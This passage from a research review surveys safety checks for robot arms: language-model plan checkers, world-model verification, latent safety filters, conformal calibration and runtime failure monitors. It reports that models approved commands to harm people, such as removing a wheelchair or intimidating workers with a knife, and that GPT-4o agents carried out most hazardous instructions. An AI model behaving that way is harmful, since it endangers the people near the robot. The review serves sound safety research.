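The predictor reduced the average number of collisions from 4.7 to 3.0 across six simulated settings, while task success barely changed (67.5% without it and 65.8% with it). But it learned to predict only collisions, so it would rank the bleach and the limescale remover by how easily the arm could reach them. A ranking also always has a safest option, even when every option is dangerous, so the planner cannot use it to decide when to refuse.

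### Do models recognise physical danger?

All the checkers that rely on language models assume that those models can recognise danger. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, tested this with SAFEL, a framework that evaluates refusing dangerous commands separately from planning safely. They built its benchmark, EmbodyGuard, from 942 household scenarios. In about 540 scenarios, the command is malicious, such as heating a cat in the microwave, and the model should refuse. In the other 400 or so, the command is reasonable but the situation contains a hazard. For example, if the command is to heat a chicken wrapped in foil, the model should agree and write a plan that removes the foil before turning on the microwave. Software steps through each plan and counts it as a success only if it deals with the hazard and reaches the goal.

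| Model | Malicious commands refused | Safe and complete plans |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 41.8% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 95.2% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.8% | 20.8% |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.1% | 0% |

The other six models were small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and none of them planned safely in more than 8% of scenarios. Llama-3.2-3B refused nearly every malicious command and accepted every reasonable one. It would have ranked as the safest of the thirteen models on a test that measured only refusals, but it wrote no safe plans. Recognising a malicious command therefore seems to require little understanding of the physical world, perhaps because the malice is clear from the wording.

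In 12% of scenarios, o1 wrote a plan with faulty syntax, which would not have hurt anyone because a robot could not run it. But in 34% it left out a necessary step, which in these scenarios is often the one that removes the hazard. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score considerably higher.

Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced its first ASIMOV benchmark, named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, along with methods for generating and amending written rules for robots. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) followed it with ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. Many of the new benchmark's scenarios come from injury reports by US hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The main models tested were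 from a later generation: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Material | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Pick the likeliest injury from four | 92.3% correct on average |
| The same | Judge whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct on average |
| The same | Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct at best |
| The same | Judge the severity of the risk after the action | 66% correct at best |
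| 164 images | Point only to objects the robot can handle safely | Rule broken in at least 38.6% of cases |
| 287 videos | Find the last moment to prevent the injury | Off by 0.75 seconds on average (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

A pre-action check mostly needs the ability in the third and fourth rows, judging what an action will do, and the models were clearly worse at this than at naming the danger. They also did worse with video than with text, with accuracy at recognising risks 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1. In a written scenario, someone has already noticed and mentioned the pill, but a robot has to find it in a camera image. The point of no return is the last moment to prevent an injury, and our mug travels 75 centimetres in 0.75 seconds.

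Jindal and colleagues found that all the models broke fewer rules when they had more time to reason, and that further training on safety examples produced models that outperformed the rest. Extra reasoning time is practical for checking a plan, because the check can take a few seconds before the arm moves. It helps less if the check has to run on a small, fast model inside the robot, because the smaller models generally scored lower.

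Google released its latest reasoning model for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. Hansen and Xu report that it beats its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models at following safety instructions and at detecting people nearby. In a separate test, it located the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That test did not involve injuries, so the figure does not show that ER 2 is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google trained an early version of the model on ASIMOV examples, which may give Google an advantage on safety questions of this kind.

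*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. These tasks are closer to what a checker has to do than multiple-choice questions about injuries. But the terms of use in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) still forbid safety-critical work, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. That seems to rule out carrying near-boiling water past someone.

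In November 2025, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, King's College London and the University of Birmingham reported worse results. They gave popular language models everyday scenarios, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home, with instructions that openly or indirectly involved injury, abuse or crime. According to Lindahl (2025), every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved of a robot taking away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane, which a collision check cannot distinguish from fetching any other object.

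Several models also called it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. A model can correctly judge that an action is feasible without approving of it. Lindahl doesn't name the models or give approval rates, so the findings show that such failures are widespread but not how often they occur.

### When the checker and the planner make the same mistake

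RoboGuard and SafeMindAgent used GPT-4o both to plan and to check. One objection is that a model that fails to recognize that two cleaning products react will write a dangerous plan and then approve it. Suppose the planner and the checker each miss 8% of dangers. About 0.6% of dangers get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 8% do if they miss the same ones, because the checker then catches none of the dangers the planner missed.

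Defenders of such checkers can reply that planners often cause dangers they would recognise if asked. GPT-4o refused 97.2% of malicious commands when asked to judge them in the SAFEL tests, but agents that used GPT-4o as their planner carried out 84.1% of hazardous instructions in the RoboSafe tests. The instructions were different, but the gap is so large that failure to recognise danger probably explains only a small part of it. Having the same model check the plan can help because it then only has to look for danger, rather than complete a task.

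RoboGuard's results fit this explanation, since GPT-4o stopped nearly all of the harmful plans that GPT-4o produced. But the planner was following a harmful instruction that the checking model never saw. The results therefore show that the checker can stop plans that come from a bad instruction, but not that it can make up for missing knowledge. To measure that, researchers would have to collect plans that were dangerous because the planner lacked knowledge, and count how many the checker caught.

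The checker can also be a different company's model, as in RoboSafe, which uses Gemini. This helps only where the two models make different mistakes, and ASIMOV-2.0 suggests that models from different companies share some. In one of its questions, the robot's gripper was a simple clamp that could not hold an object off-centre. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grip.

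Checkers that are not language models miss different dangers. A fixed list of incompatible chemicals will catch bleach and acid every time, but it cannot catch a danger that nobody listed. AgentSpec's fixed rules let through about two-thirds of the hazardous instructions. It therefore makes sense to use a list for the worst known combinations and a model for everything else.

Neither helps if the vision software labels the bleach as water. A barcode on the bottle would do more to prevent that accident than a second model.

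## Simulating the outcome with a learned model

Suppose the arm has to pour the near-boiling water from the mug into a teapot. A collision check can keep the mug away from the person's hand, and a written rule can forbid pouring near a laptop, but neither predicts where the water will go. That depends on the tilt, the shape of the rim and how the water is already moving, and no convenient equation covers all of these. There is no convenient equation for a towel sliding out of a gripper either. For such actions, the robot can use a world model, which learns from recordings what tends to happen after a movement.

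A typical world model has an encoder that compresses camera images into a long list of numbers, called the latent state. A second network takes the latent state and a proposed action and predicts the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back in produces a longer forecast, called a rollout. Some models can also turn the forecast into pictures, but a check doesn't need them, because another network can evaluate the latent state directly.

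### Verify2Act

A check based on a world model usually runs in a loop. The planner proposes several actions, the world model predicts the outcome of each, a scoring program rates the predictions, and the robot carries out the best action, or none if all of them score badly. Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, built such a loop for a cheap robot arm that moves coloured blocks. If the instruction is to put the red block to the left of the blue one, it works like this:

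1. GPT-4o looks at the camera image and proposes three plans of up to four steps, each written as a short phrase.
2. The world model predicts the latent state after each step. It also receives the last few camera frames, so that a block hidden behind the gripper does not vanish from the forecast.
3. A separate network, the critic, gives each plan two scores. One measures whether each predicted state follows plausibly from the one before. The other estimates the probability that the red block ends up left of the blue one.
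4. If the best plan scores at least 0.5, the robot carries it out. Otherwise GPT-4o revises its proposals, at most twice.
5. If no plan has passed by then, the robot carries out an unverified plan anyway.

It is reasonable for a robot arm to run an unverified plan when a mistake only means picking up a block again, but the arm should stay still when the plan involves near-boiling water.

Eze and Crick ran six tasks ten times each with their own world model, with an earlier one called RLA-WM, with a model that generates pictures of the outcome, and with no world model. In a separate test on 42 real scenes, they measured how often the two latent models, their own and RLA-WM, ranked a correct plan first using unprocessed camera images. Random ranking would put a correct plan first about 6% of the time.

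| World model | Tasks completed | Executed plans that were correct | Executed plans that passed the check | Correct plan ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.3% | – | – |
| Picture generator | 46.7% | 93.3% | – | – |
| RLA-WM | 61.7% | 95.0% | 61.8% | 23.8% |
| Verify2Act's own | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 71.4% |

Better planning explains only a small part of the gain in completed tasks. GPT-4o alone chose a wrong plan in about 4 of 60 runs, but Verify2Act completed 18 more runs than GPT-4o. So most of the difference comes from fewer dropped or misplaced blocks, although every method used the same movement skills. Verify2Act may have picked plans that were easier to carry out, or the difference may be due to chance.

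The results for RLA-WM show that a check can be of little use when its world model is weak. About 38% of the plans the robot executed had not passed the check within the allowed number of attempts. These plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans that had passed, so the verdict was almost useless for predicting the outcome. Only 5% of the executed plans were wrong, which means that at least a third of all executed plans were correct ones that the critic had failed to approve. Blocking unapproved plans would have left the arm idle in many runs without making it noticeably safer.

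Verify2Act's critic approved every plan that the robot executed, and all of them were correct. But the tasks were easy to plan, so the test gives little evidence about scenes in which every proposal is bad. In a harder simulated task, assembling nuts in a cluttered scene, only 61.8% of accepted plans succeeded. The critic was still useful, because the whole system completed 58% of these runs, compared with 17% for GPT-4o alone.

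The system has a more basic gap as a safety check. Eze and Crick trained the world model in a simulation where blocks simply move to their new positions and the arm does not appear, so the model cannot learn that the arm might knock over a mug on the way. The critic also scores only whether the forecast is plausible and the goal is met. To protect the person at our bench, the system would need another score for damage, and training data that include examples of damage.

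### D-World: a simulation that the robot corrects as it works

When a neural network makes a wrong prediction, it is hard to tell which part of the network to fix. *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) describes a system that keeps its model of the scene in a form that people and software can inspect. A language model uses the robot's camera images to write a digital twin, which is a physics simulation of the actual scene. The twin lists each object's position and properties such as thickness, mass and friction.

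A second language-model agent searches for movements in the twin and proposes an action chunk with the outcome it expects, including which objects should move. The software simulates the chunk in the latest version of the twin. The real arm moves only if the simulated motion stays within the robot's limits and produces the expected outcome. Unlike Verify2Act, D-World does not act when its check keeps failing. It ends the task after two rounds in a row without an acceptable chunk.

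After each chunk, the software compares the prediction with what the robot measured. In one test, the twin predicted that the gripper would lift a slice of bread, but the real slice stayed in its rack. The agent proposed that the bread was 12 millimetres thick instead of 20. The software replayed the failed grasp with the new value, and the simulated slice slipped too. The error in the bread's position, as seen by the depth cameras, fell from 201 to 11 millimetres. D-World accepts such a change only if no measured error grows by more than a set tolerance in the replay.

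This narrows the gap between simulation and reality, but the robot had to fail at the grasp before it could learn the thickness. Such a failure is harmless with bread, but the first failed grasp of a full mug of near-boiling water could cause the accident that the simulation is meant to prevent.

Wen and Wang also work out when it pays to run a harmless test before a risky movement. If the test takes *C*probe minutes, including the time to update the twin, and a failure costs *C*fail minutes, then testing first saves time on average whenever the movement's chance of success is below

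1 − *C*probe / *C*fail.

If a test takes 6 minutes and a failure wastes an hour, the arm should test first when its chance of success is below 90%. If the loss is permanent, *C*fail becomes very large and the threshold approaches 100%, so the arm should almost always test first. This result assumes that the test does no harm and shows for certain whether the action would succeed. For our mug, a trial with cold water would be a good candidate for such a test.

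The main practical problem is that the check is slow. In a test with a towel, each planning call took 3 to 6 minutes and each reconstruction of the scene took about 20 minutes, while the arm moved for only seconds per chunk of actions. The evidence is also thin, because Wen and Wang report individual episodes with a towel and a toaster, without success rates or a comparison with other methods. The check simulates only a single best guess of the scene and doesn't limit contact forces. If the simulation's friction value is a little too high, the robot may drop the mug even though its grasp passed the check.

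### Latent safety filters

A robot that has to react within a fraction of a second cannot simulate every plan at length. Nakamura and colleagues therefore do their backward calculation in advance. Their software learns from many rollouts the value *V* of each latent state, which is the smallest safety margin the robot can still maintain. During use, the world model predicts only one step ahead. If *V* for the predicted state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, a second policy, trained to keep the margin as large as possible, takes over. On the real arm, this check ran 15 times per second.

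The training data for the bag of sweets came from 1,300 recordings. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150. People marked only the images in which sweets had visibly spilled, and the backward calculation covered the earlier moments.

The filter reduced the size of spills as well as their number. The unfiltered policy often emptied about 85% of the bag. Of the four filtered runs that still had a spill, three lost a single sweet and the fourth lost 24% of the bag. The filter also interfered little with a well-trained policy, which suggests that it does not work simply by blocking most movements.

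The filter was trained only on red Skittles bags, but it also prevented spills from green and purple ones and on a table covered with a black cloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the world model had no basis for predicting how they would behave. A filter trained on ceramic mugs could make the same mistake with a paper cup, which looks like a mug but buckles when the gripper squeezes it.

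Each filter also covers only the failures it was trained to avoid, and adding another normally requires a new calculation. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that can accept a new failure to avoid while the robot is running, but the world model still has to be able to predict that failure.

### Errors that grow with the length of the forecast

Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so errors accumulate. Suppose a world model puts the water level in our mug 1 millimetre too low, and each further step increases the error by 5%. After 50 steps, the length of one π0.7 chunk, the error is about 11 millimetres, which is more than the 10 millimetres of free space we allowed below the rim. The model could then predict a dry bench when the water will spill.

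*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes two world models that predicted a four-legged robot's joint angles to within 0.03 radians for 32 steps, the length they had been trained on. By step 96, the robot had collapsed in one model's prediction, while in the other's it still held a realistic pose at step 160. A model's forecast can be accurate for half a second but useless after two seconds, and this may not be apparent until someone tests the longer forecast.

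A planner can make these errors worse by searching for actions that score well. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that the planner may find trajectories that look good only because the model is wrong about them. For instance, if the model underestimates splashing during fast pours, a planner looking for the quickest safe pour will tend to choose a fast one that splashes more than predicted. The paper reviews several remedies, such as returning regularly to fresh observations, and concludes that none removes the problem.

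World models seem more reliable for comparing policies than for judging a single movement. In *Mem-World* (2026), success rates inside a world model had a correlation of 0.97 with those on a real robot across five tasks. An older model reached 0.85 and did notably worse on long tasks. But a model can rank policies correctly and still be too optimistic about all of them. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both of its world models made tasks look easier than they were. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found instead that its pretrained models underestimated how well policies would do. For a pre-action check, optimism is the more dangerous error because it lets harmful actions through.

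### Harms that the training data do not contain

Pouring was particularly difficult for the pretrained models in *WEAVER*. The paper suggests this is because flowing grains are rare in the training data and inherently hard to model. Serious accidents are rarer still, since people who record robot demonstrations try to avoid them.

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of convincing but false prediction. The encoder may misread the scene before any forecast starts, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a familiar one. The model may ignore the proposed action and predict what usually happens. Or the forecast may drift into an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play. All three were concentrated where training data were scarce.

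A model that ignores the robot's action is especially bad for a safety check. If mugs stayed upright in almost every recording it learned from, the model may predict an upright mug whether the arm tilts it by 5 degrees or 50, and the check will approve both tilts.

Hansen and Wang also developed warning signs that need no labelled examples. One measures how much a predicted state changes when it is converted into a picture and back. A large change suggests that the prediction is unlike the data the model was trained on. In about 9,000 test sequences, the warning signs rose with the actual error, though these sequences came from the same 200 tasks as the training data.

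They then used the warning signs to choose new training data, by carrying out the movements whose predictions looked least reliable. The model adapted to unfamiliar environments with as few as 50 new recordings. This is a good method in a simulator, but it would make an arm holding a full mug of hot water carry out the movements that the model predicts least reliably.

### Confident predictions that are wrong

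A common way to detect an unreliable forecast is to train several networks on the same data and check whether their predictions differ. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this method because ordinary latent filters can overestimate safety in unfamiliar scenes. Its filter treats a state as unsafe when the predictions differ widely.

But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested the method on a simulated car that crossed a slippery patch absent from the training data, where it went 1.5 times as fast as usual. The networks' disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed.

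Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes a moment later. They use the recent errors to set a radius *q* and then replace the value of the predicted state *ẑ* with the worst value nearby:

*V̄*(*ẑ*) = min { *V*(*z*) : ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖ ≤ *q* }.

If the predictions have been accurate, *q* is small and the filter behaves almost as before. If they have been poor, the filter accounts for a wider range of states and intervenes sooner. In one simulated task, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The unmodified latent filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the modified one steered the arm away in time.

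They also replayed recorded throws on a real arm, which tossed a tomato from a dustpan towards a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best rival filter. The extra calculation raised the time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for an arm controlled 15 times per second.

This method reacts to errors, so it can help only if the world model makes a visible mistake before the dangerous one. For this reason, the filter starts with its largest permitted radius. But if predictions are good throughout a carry until the handle slips unexpectedly, the correction will come too late. Cao and Bansal state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

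A good match between prediction and observation can also be misleading. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, found that runs with more accurate predictions were usually more successful. In some tasks, however, failed runs had the more accurate predictions, because the robot had stalled and a motionless scene is easy to predict. Accurate predictions of a mug standing on a bench are therefore weak evidence that the model will predict the pour that follows correctly.

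### Planners that do not use the simulator well

An accurate simulator helps only if the planner uses its predictions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families the option of simulating an action before taking it. In the interactive tasks, which included moving objects with a simulated arm, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Any failure to benefit came from how the models used them.

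Some models called the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. Larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones, apparently because they relied on their own reasoning. Models misused about 15% of the simulator's predictions, and access to the simulator lowered performance by up to 5%. In the interactive tasks, most models except the GPT-5 family did worse on average with it.

These models are no longer current, and newer ones may use simulators better. Still, the results are a reason not to let the planner decide whether to simulate. Requiring models to simulate first did not reliably help either, since they still had to interpret the prediction. In D-World, the software simulates every chunk and blocks it if the stated conditions fail, so the agent cannot skip the simulation or explain away a bad result. However, the agent writes some of those conditions itself and may leave out one that matters.

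### Calibrating the check on real outcomes

A world model's score is not a probability of harm. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out that a region a model labels as 90% likely may not contain 90% of the true outcomes. To find out how often a check will miss a spill, engineers have to compare its scores with what happened.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this with few assumptions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to warning systems that rely on simulated futures, and one of their suggested uses is a robot barista that may spill hot coffee. In its simplest form, the method works as follows for our arm:

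1. Collect *N* trials in which the arm really spilled water. For each, record the safety score that the check gave beforehand.
2. Set the warning threshold at the highest of these scores.
3. From then on, warn whenever a proposed movement scores at or below the threshold.

The check misses a future spill only if that spill scores higher than all *N* recorded ones. If the new spill is of the same kind as the old ones, each of the *N* + 1 spills is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability of a miss is at most 1/(*N* + 1). *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) proves the same limit for a method that compares the robot's state with earlier unsafe ones. The table applies this limit to a case where 2% of carries end in a spill.

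| Guaranteed miss rate | Real spills needed | Carries needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | about 950 |
| 1% | 99 | about 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 50,000 |

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the world model is. A bad model produces false alarms instead of extra misses, because a single real spill with a high score raises the threshold for every later movement. Too few examples also cause false alarms. Luo and colleagues show that, for a broad class of such systems, the false alarm rate is at least 1 − (*N* + 1)ε, where *N* is the number of recorded spills and ε is the permitted miss rate. With nine recorded spills and a permitted miss rate of 1%, the check has to block at least 90% of harmless carries.

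A miss rate of 5% means that the check misses 5% of the carries that would spill, not 5% of all carries. To find how often a cup spills without warning, Feldman and colleagues multiply the miss rate by the rate at which the policy gets into trouble. If 2% of carries would spill, one carry in 1,000 spills without warning. In a café where the arm carries 200 cups a day, that is about one such spill every five days.

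### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation requires the new dangerous situation to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that any order of the old and new cases would have been equally likely. A new mug design or a worn gripper could break this assumption. An update to the policy could also break it, because the robot may then spill in new ways. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour among the reasons such guarantees may not strictly hold in use.

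Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average across possible sets of spills. One set of 19 spills might give a miss rate of 2% and another 9%. Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to a driver who will probably face at most one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. If 100 arms run the same check and it fails on a new cup, they may all miss the same danger on the same day.

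Developers can also easily calibrate the wrong thing. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* sets its threshold from normal runs, which limits false alarms but gives no definite guarantee about missed failures. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates the size of a world model's prediction errors on expert demonstrations, using 80,000 to 200,000 examples per task. Ordinary movements are easy to collect in such numbers, but they do not show how the model behaves just before an accident.

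When harm is irreversible, each real example used to calibrate the miss rate is a permanent loss. Certifying a check for scalds at a 1% miss rate would require 99 people to be scalded, which is unacceptable, and a laboratory can destroy a patient's last blood sample only once. Simulated accidents are easy to produce, but they are exchangeable with real ones only if the simulation is accurate, and the calibration is supposed to test that accuracy.

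Engineers can partly avoid this by calibrating on an earlier, harmless event. In the method of Feldman and colleagues, a person watches the robot and stops it when it looks unsafe, so near misses count as examples. The guarantee then covers situations in which that person would have intervened, which may not include every real accident. For our arm, spills of cold water on an empty bench would work well, since cold water moves much like hot water and 99 spills would only be a nuisance. But these trials would leave out carries in which someone reaches across or bumps the arm, which are the most likely to scald a person.

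## Checks before action compared with monitoring during action

A runtime monitor can respond if someone who was sitting still when the check ran reaches across the bench a moment later. While the arm moves, the monitor repeatedly senses the scene, decides whether something is going wrong, and responds if so, for example with a protective stop, an automatic halt that a safety device triggers.

If the camera takes 0.03 seconds to deliver an image, the software takes 0.05 seconds to find a hand in it, and the command takes 0.02 seconds to reach the motors, these steps use up our arm's whole reaction time of 0.1 seconds before it starts to brake.

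### Keeping people at a distance

Speed and separation monitoring tracks the distance between a robot and the nearest person, and slows or stops the robot before that distance becomes too short. The rules for the distance are in Annex L of ISO 10218-2. They are normative, unlike the contact limits in Annex M, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply them.

The calculation adds up everything that can close the gap before the robot is at rest. With constant braking, its usual form is

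*S* = *v*H(*t*R + *t*B) + *v*R*t*R + *v*R²/2*a* + *C* + *Z*.

Here *v*H and *v*R are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*R is the reaction time, *t*B is the braking time and *a* is the braking rate. *C* allows for how far a person can reach past the point where the sensor detects them, and *Z* covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If a person walks towards our arm at 1.6 metres per second, the formula gives 0.68 metres before any allowances, the same distance as in the shield example. The table breaks the distance down for four arm speeds:

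| Arm speed (m/s) | Time to stop (s) | Person covers (cm) | Arm covers (cm) | Minimum distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 80 | 60 | 140 |

A monitor can use such a table to slow the arm in stages as someone approaches, which interrupts the work less than a full stop. Slowing the arm reduces the separation it needs, but even an arm that barely moves needs 16 centimetres of separation, because the person covers that distance during the reaction time.

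Allowances for reach and position error can add more to the minimum distance than movement does. If a scanner near the floor detects a person's legs while their outstretched hand is 80 centimetres ahead, and the position errors add up to 5 centimetres, the minimum distance for our robot arm rises from 0.68 to 1.53 metres. A camera above the bench that tracks hands directly would need a much smaller allowance for reach, but it may fail to detect a hand hidden behind the arm.

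This kind of monitor responds only to people, so it does not intervene if the mug starts to slip while everyone is at a safe distance.

### Failure detectors for learned policies

To notice a bad grip or a wrong object, a monitor needs some sign that the policy itself is failing. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that looks for this sign in the numbers a policy computes internally as it turns images into movements. When a policy is failing, these numbers tend to fall in the same region, even across different tasks. A small neural network trained on recorded successes and failures turns these numbers into a failure score, and the robot stops or asks for help when the score crosses a threshold.

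On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It adds less than a millisecond to each prediction. Methods that have the policy propose many movements and measure how much those movements differ are slower. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compared its own detector with three methods that needed 32 samples each time, and tested them on recordings because they could not run in real time.

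SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction, calibrated on successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out that even this guarantee may fail on unfamiliar tasks, because developers have no runs of those tasks to calibrate on. In a test reported in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a detector modelled on SAFE interrupted 26.5% of successful runs, against a false-alarm target of 5%.

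A monitor can also raise its alarm too late. In one of SAFE's examples on a real arm, the alarm came after an object had slipped out of the gripper. An alarm at that point is useful if the object is a towel, which the arm can pick up again, but it is too late to keep a full mug from spilling.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tried to raise alarms earlier. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the failure, and counted a detection only if it came by the time the mistake became apparent. Their main measure is the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random from the start would score about 20%.

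VLA-TuG scored between 39% and 48% on unfamiliar simulated tasks. On a real arm, it scored 47.6% on familiar tasks but 25.8% on unfamiliar ones, where a version of SAFE scored 25.1%. Both therefore did only slightly better than chance in the setting that matters most for a general-purpose robot, although the real-robot data covered just eight tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues also set limits on false alarms and missed detections together. If the calibration data cannot support both limits, their method returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 cases, depending on the limits. In the remaining cases, the false alarm limit held on unfamiliar tasks 40–86% of the time, compared with at most 21% for older methods. Returning no threshold seems the right behaviour for a safety device, because the developer then learns before deployment that the detector is not good enough.

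Limits on both errors also make it possible to work out how often an alarm is correct. If a share π of runs would fail, the detector catches at least a share β of them in time, and it interrupts at most a share α of the good runs, then the probability that an alarm is correct is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

Suppose 2% of a robot arm's carries would end in a spill, and a detector catches 80% of those but also interrupts 10% of the rest. About six in seven of its alarms would then interrupt a carry that would not have ended in a spill. People who work beside the arm may start to ignore the alarms or switch the detector off.

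### Whether the alarm comes in time

The best results come from a narrower task that resembles our mug example. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) had an arm carry a box on a flat tray at its maximum joint speed, with only friction holding the box in place. To find the point of no return, the last moment at which an emergency stop would save the box, they replayed the movement from a run in which the box had fallen and stopped the arm partway through. If the box stayed on the tray, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, they tried an earlier one, until they had found that moment.

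Shangguan and colleagues' detector uses two cameras to measure how the box shifts relative to the tray, and combines this with the arm's joint positions and speeds. On the real arm it had a precision of 94.4% and a recall of 98.5%. Recall normally means the share of failures detected, but the researchers counted late alarms against precision rather than recall. Even if all the incorrect alarms were late, the detector caught about 93% of the falls in time.

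On average, the alarm came after 93% of the available time had passed. Shangguan and colleagues consider a late alarm ideal, as long as it still comes in time, because the arm loses less time. In one run, the box would have fallen after 0.86 seconds. The arm slowed down as the predicted risk rose and finished safely in 1.3 seconds instead of the planned 1.2. Slowing down from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. An earlier alarm would be better if the arm were carrying near-boiling water. If an alarm is useful only in the first 0.8 seconds of a carry, one that comes at 93% of that time leaves less than 0.06 seconds to spare.

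A monitor for a wider range of tasks needs a prediction of what should happen before it can detect a deviation. In *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a simulated household robot carries out actions in chunks of 50 steps at 10 steps per second, so its policy may receive no new image for 5 seconds. Meanwhile, a world model predicts what the camera should show if the remaining actions are working. If the difference between the predicted and actual images persists or grows, the monitor raises an alarm and the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk.

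Rewriting the robot's actions takes 0.3 seconds, and the robot continues with the old ones in the meantime. Liu and colleagues therefore count an alarm as timely only if the new actions can start while at least one of their tested repairs would still work. In tests with deliberate disturbances, such as pushing an object, the monitor raised a timely alarm in 77.9% of the cases that needed one, and it interrupted 4.8% of normal successful runs. A version that ignored the robot's planned actions raised timely alarms in only 48.6% of the cases that needed one. It could not tell whether a moving object was being carried by the robot or slipping.

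A timely alarm often did not prevent failure. One repair rescued 16.9% of the runs that would have failed, but caused 2.8% of those that would have succeeded to fail. To study this problem, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues returned a simulated robot to saved moments in 66 failed runs and tried different responses from each. They counted a moment as recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least 50%.

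If the policy simply continued, only 14 of the 66 runs contained a recoverable moment. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released any object it held and backed away before trying again, raised this to 34. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm would have helped little with either response. Developers may therefore improve monitoring more with a better recovery manoeuvre than with a more accurate detector.

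The same team calculated how many false alarms are tolerable if a robot restarts the task after each one. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would lose more time than it saved if it interrupted more than 2.0–3.3% of good runs. But all the failures in these simulations were timeouts, and the calculation included only time and resets. A scald is much worse than a restart, so many more false alarms would be acceptable for our mug. Kim and colleagues list intervention triggered by uncertainty among the immature parts of the field, which fits these results.

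### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by stopping the robot, however good the detector is. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider analysed monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it before it breaks a rule. He showed that they can enforce only rules whose violation occurs at a definite step, because a monitor can use only information about what has happened so far.

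"The mug must never enter the occupied part of the bench" is a rule of this kind, but "The robot must eventually turn off the stove" is not, because the robot might still turn the stove off later, however long it has been on. A ten-minute limit would make a violation definite, but halting the robot at that point would leave the stove on. The monitor would need to turn off the stove itself or have the robot do it.

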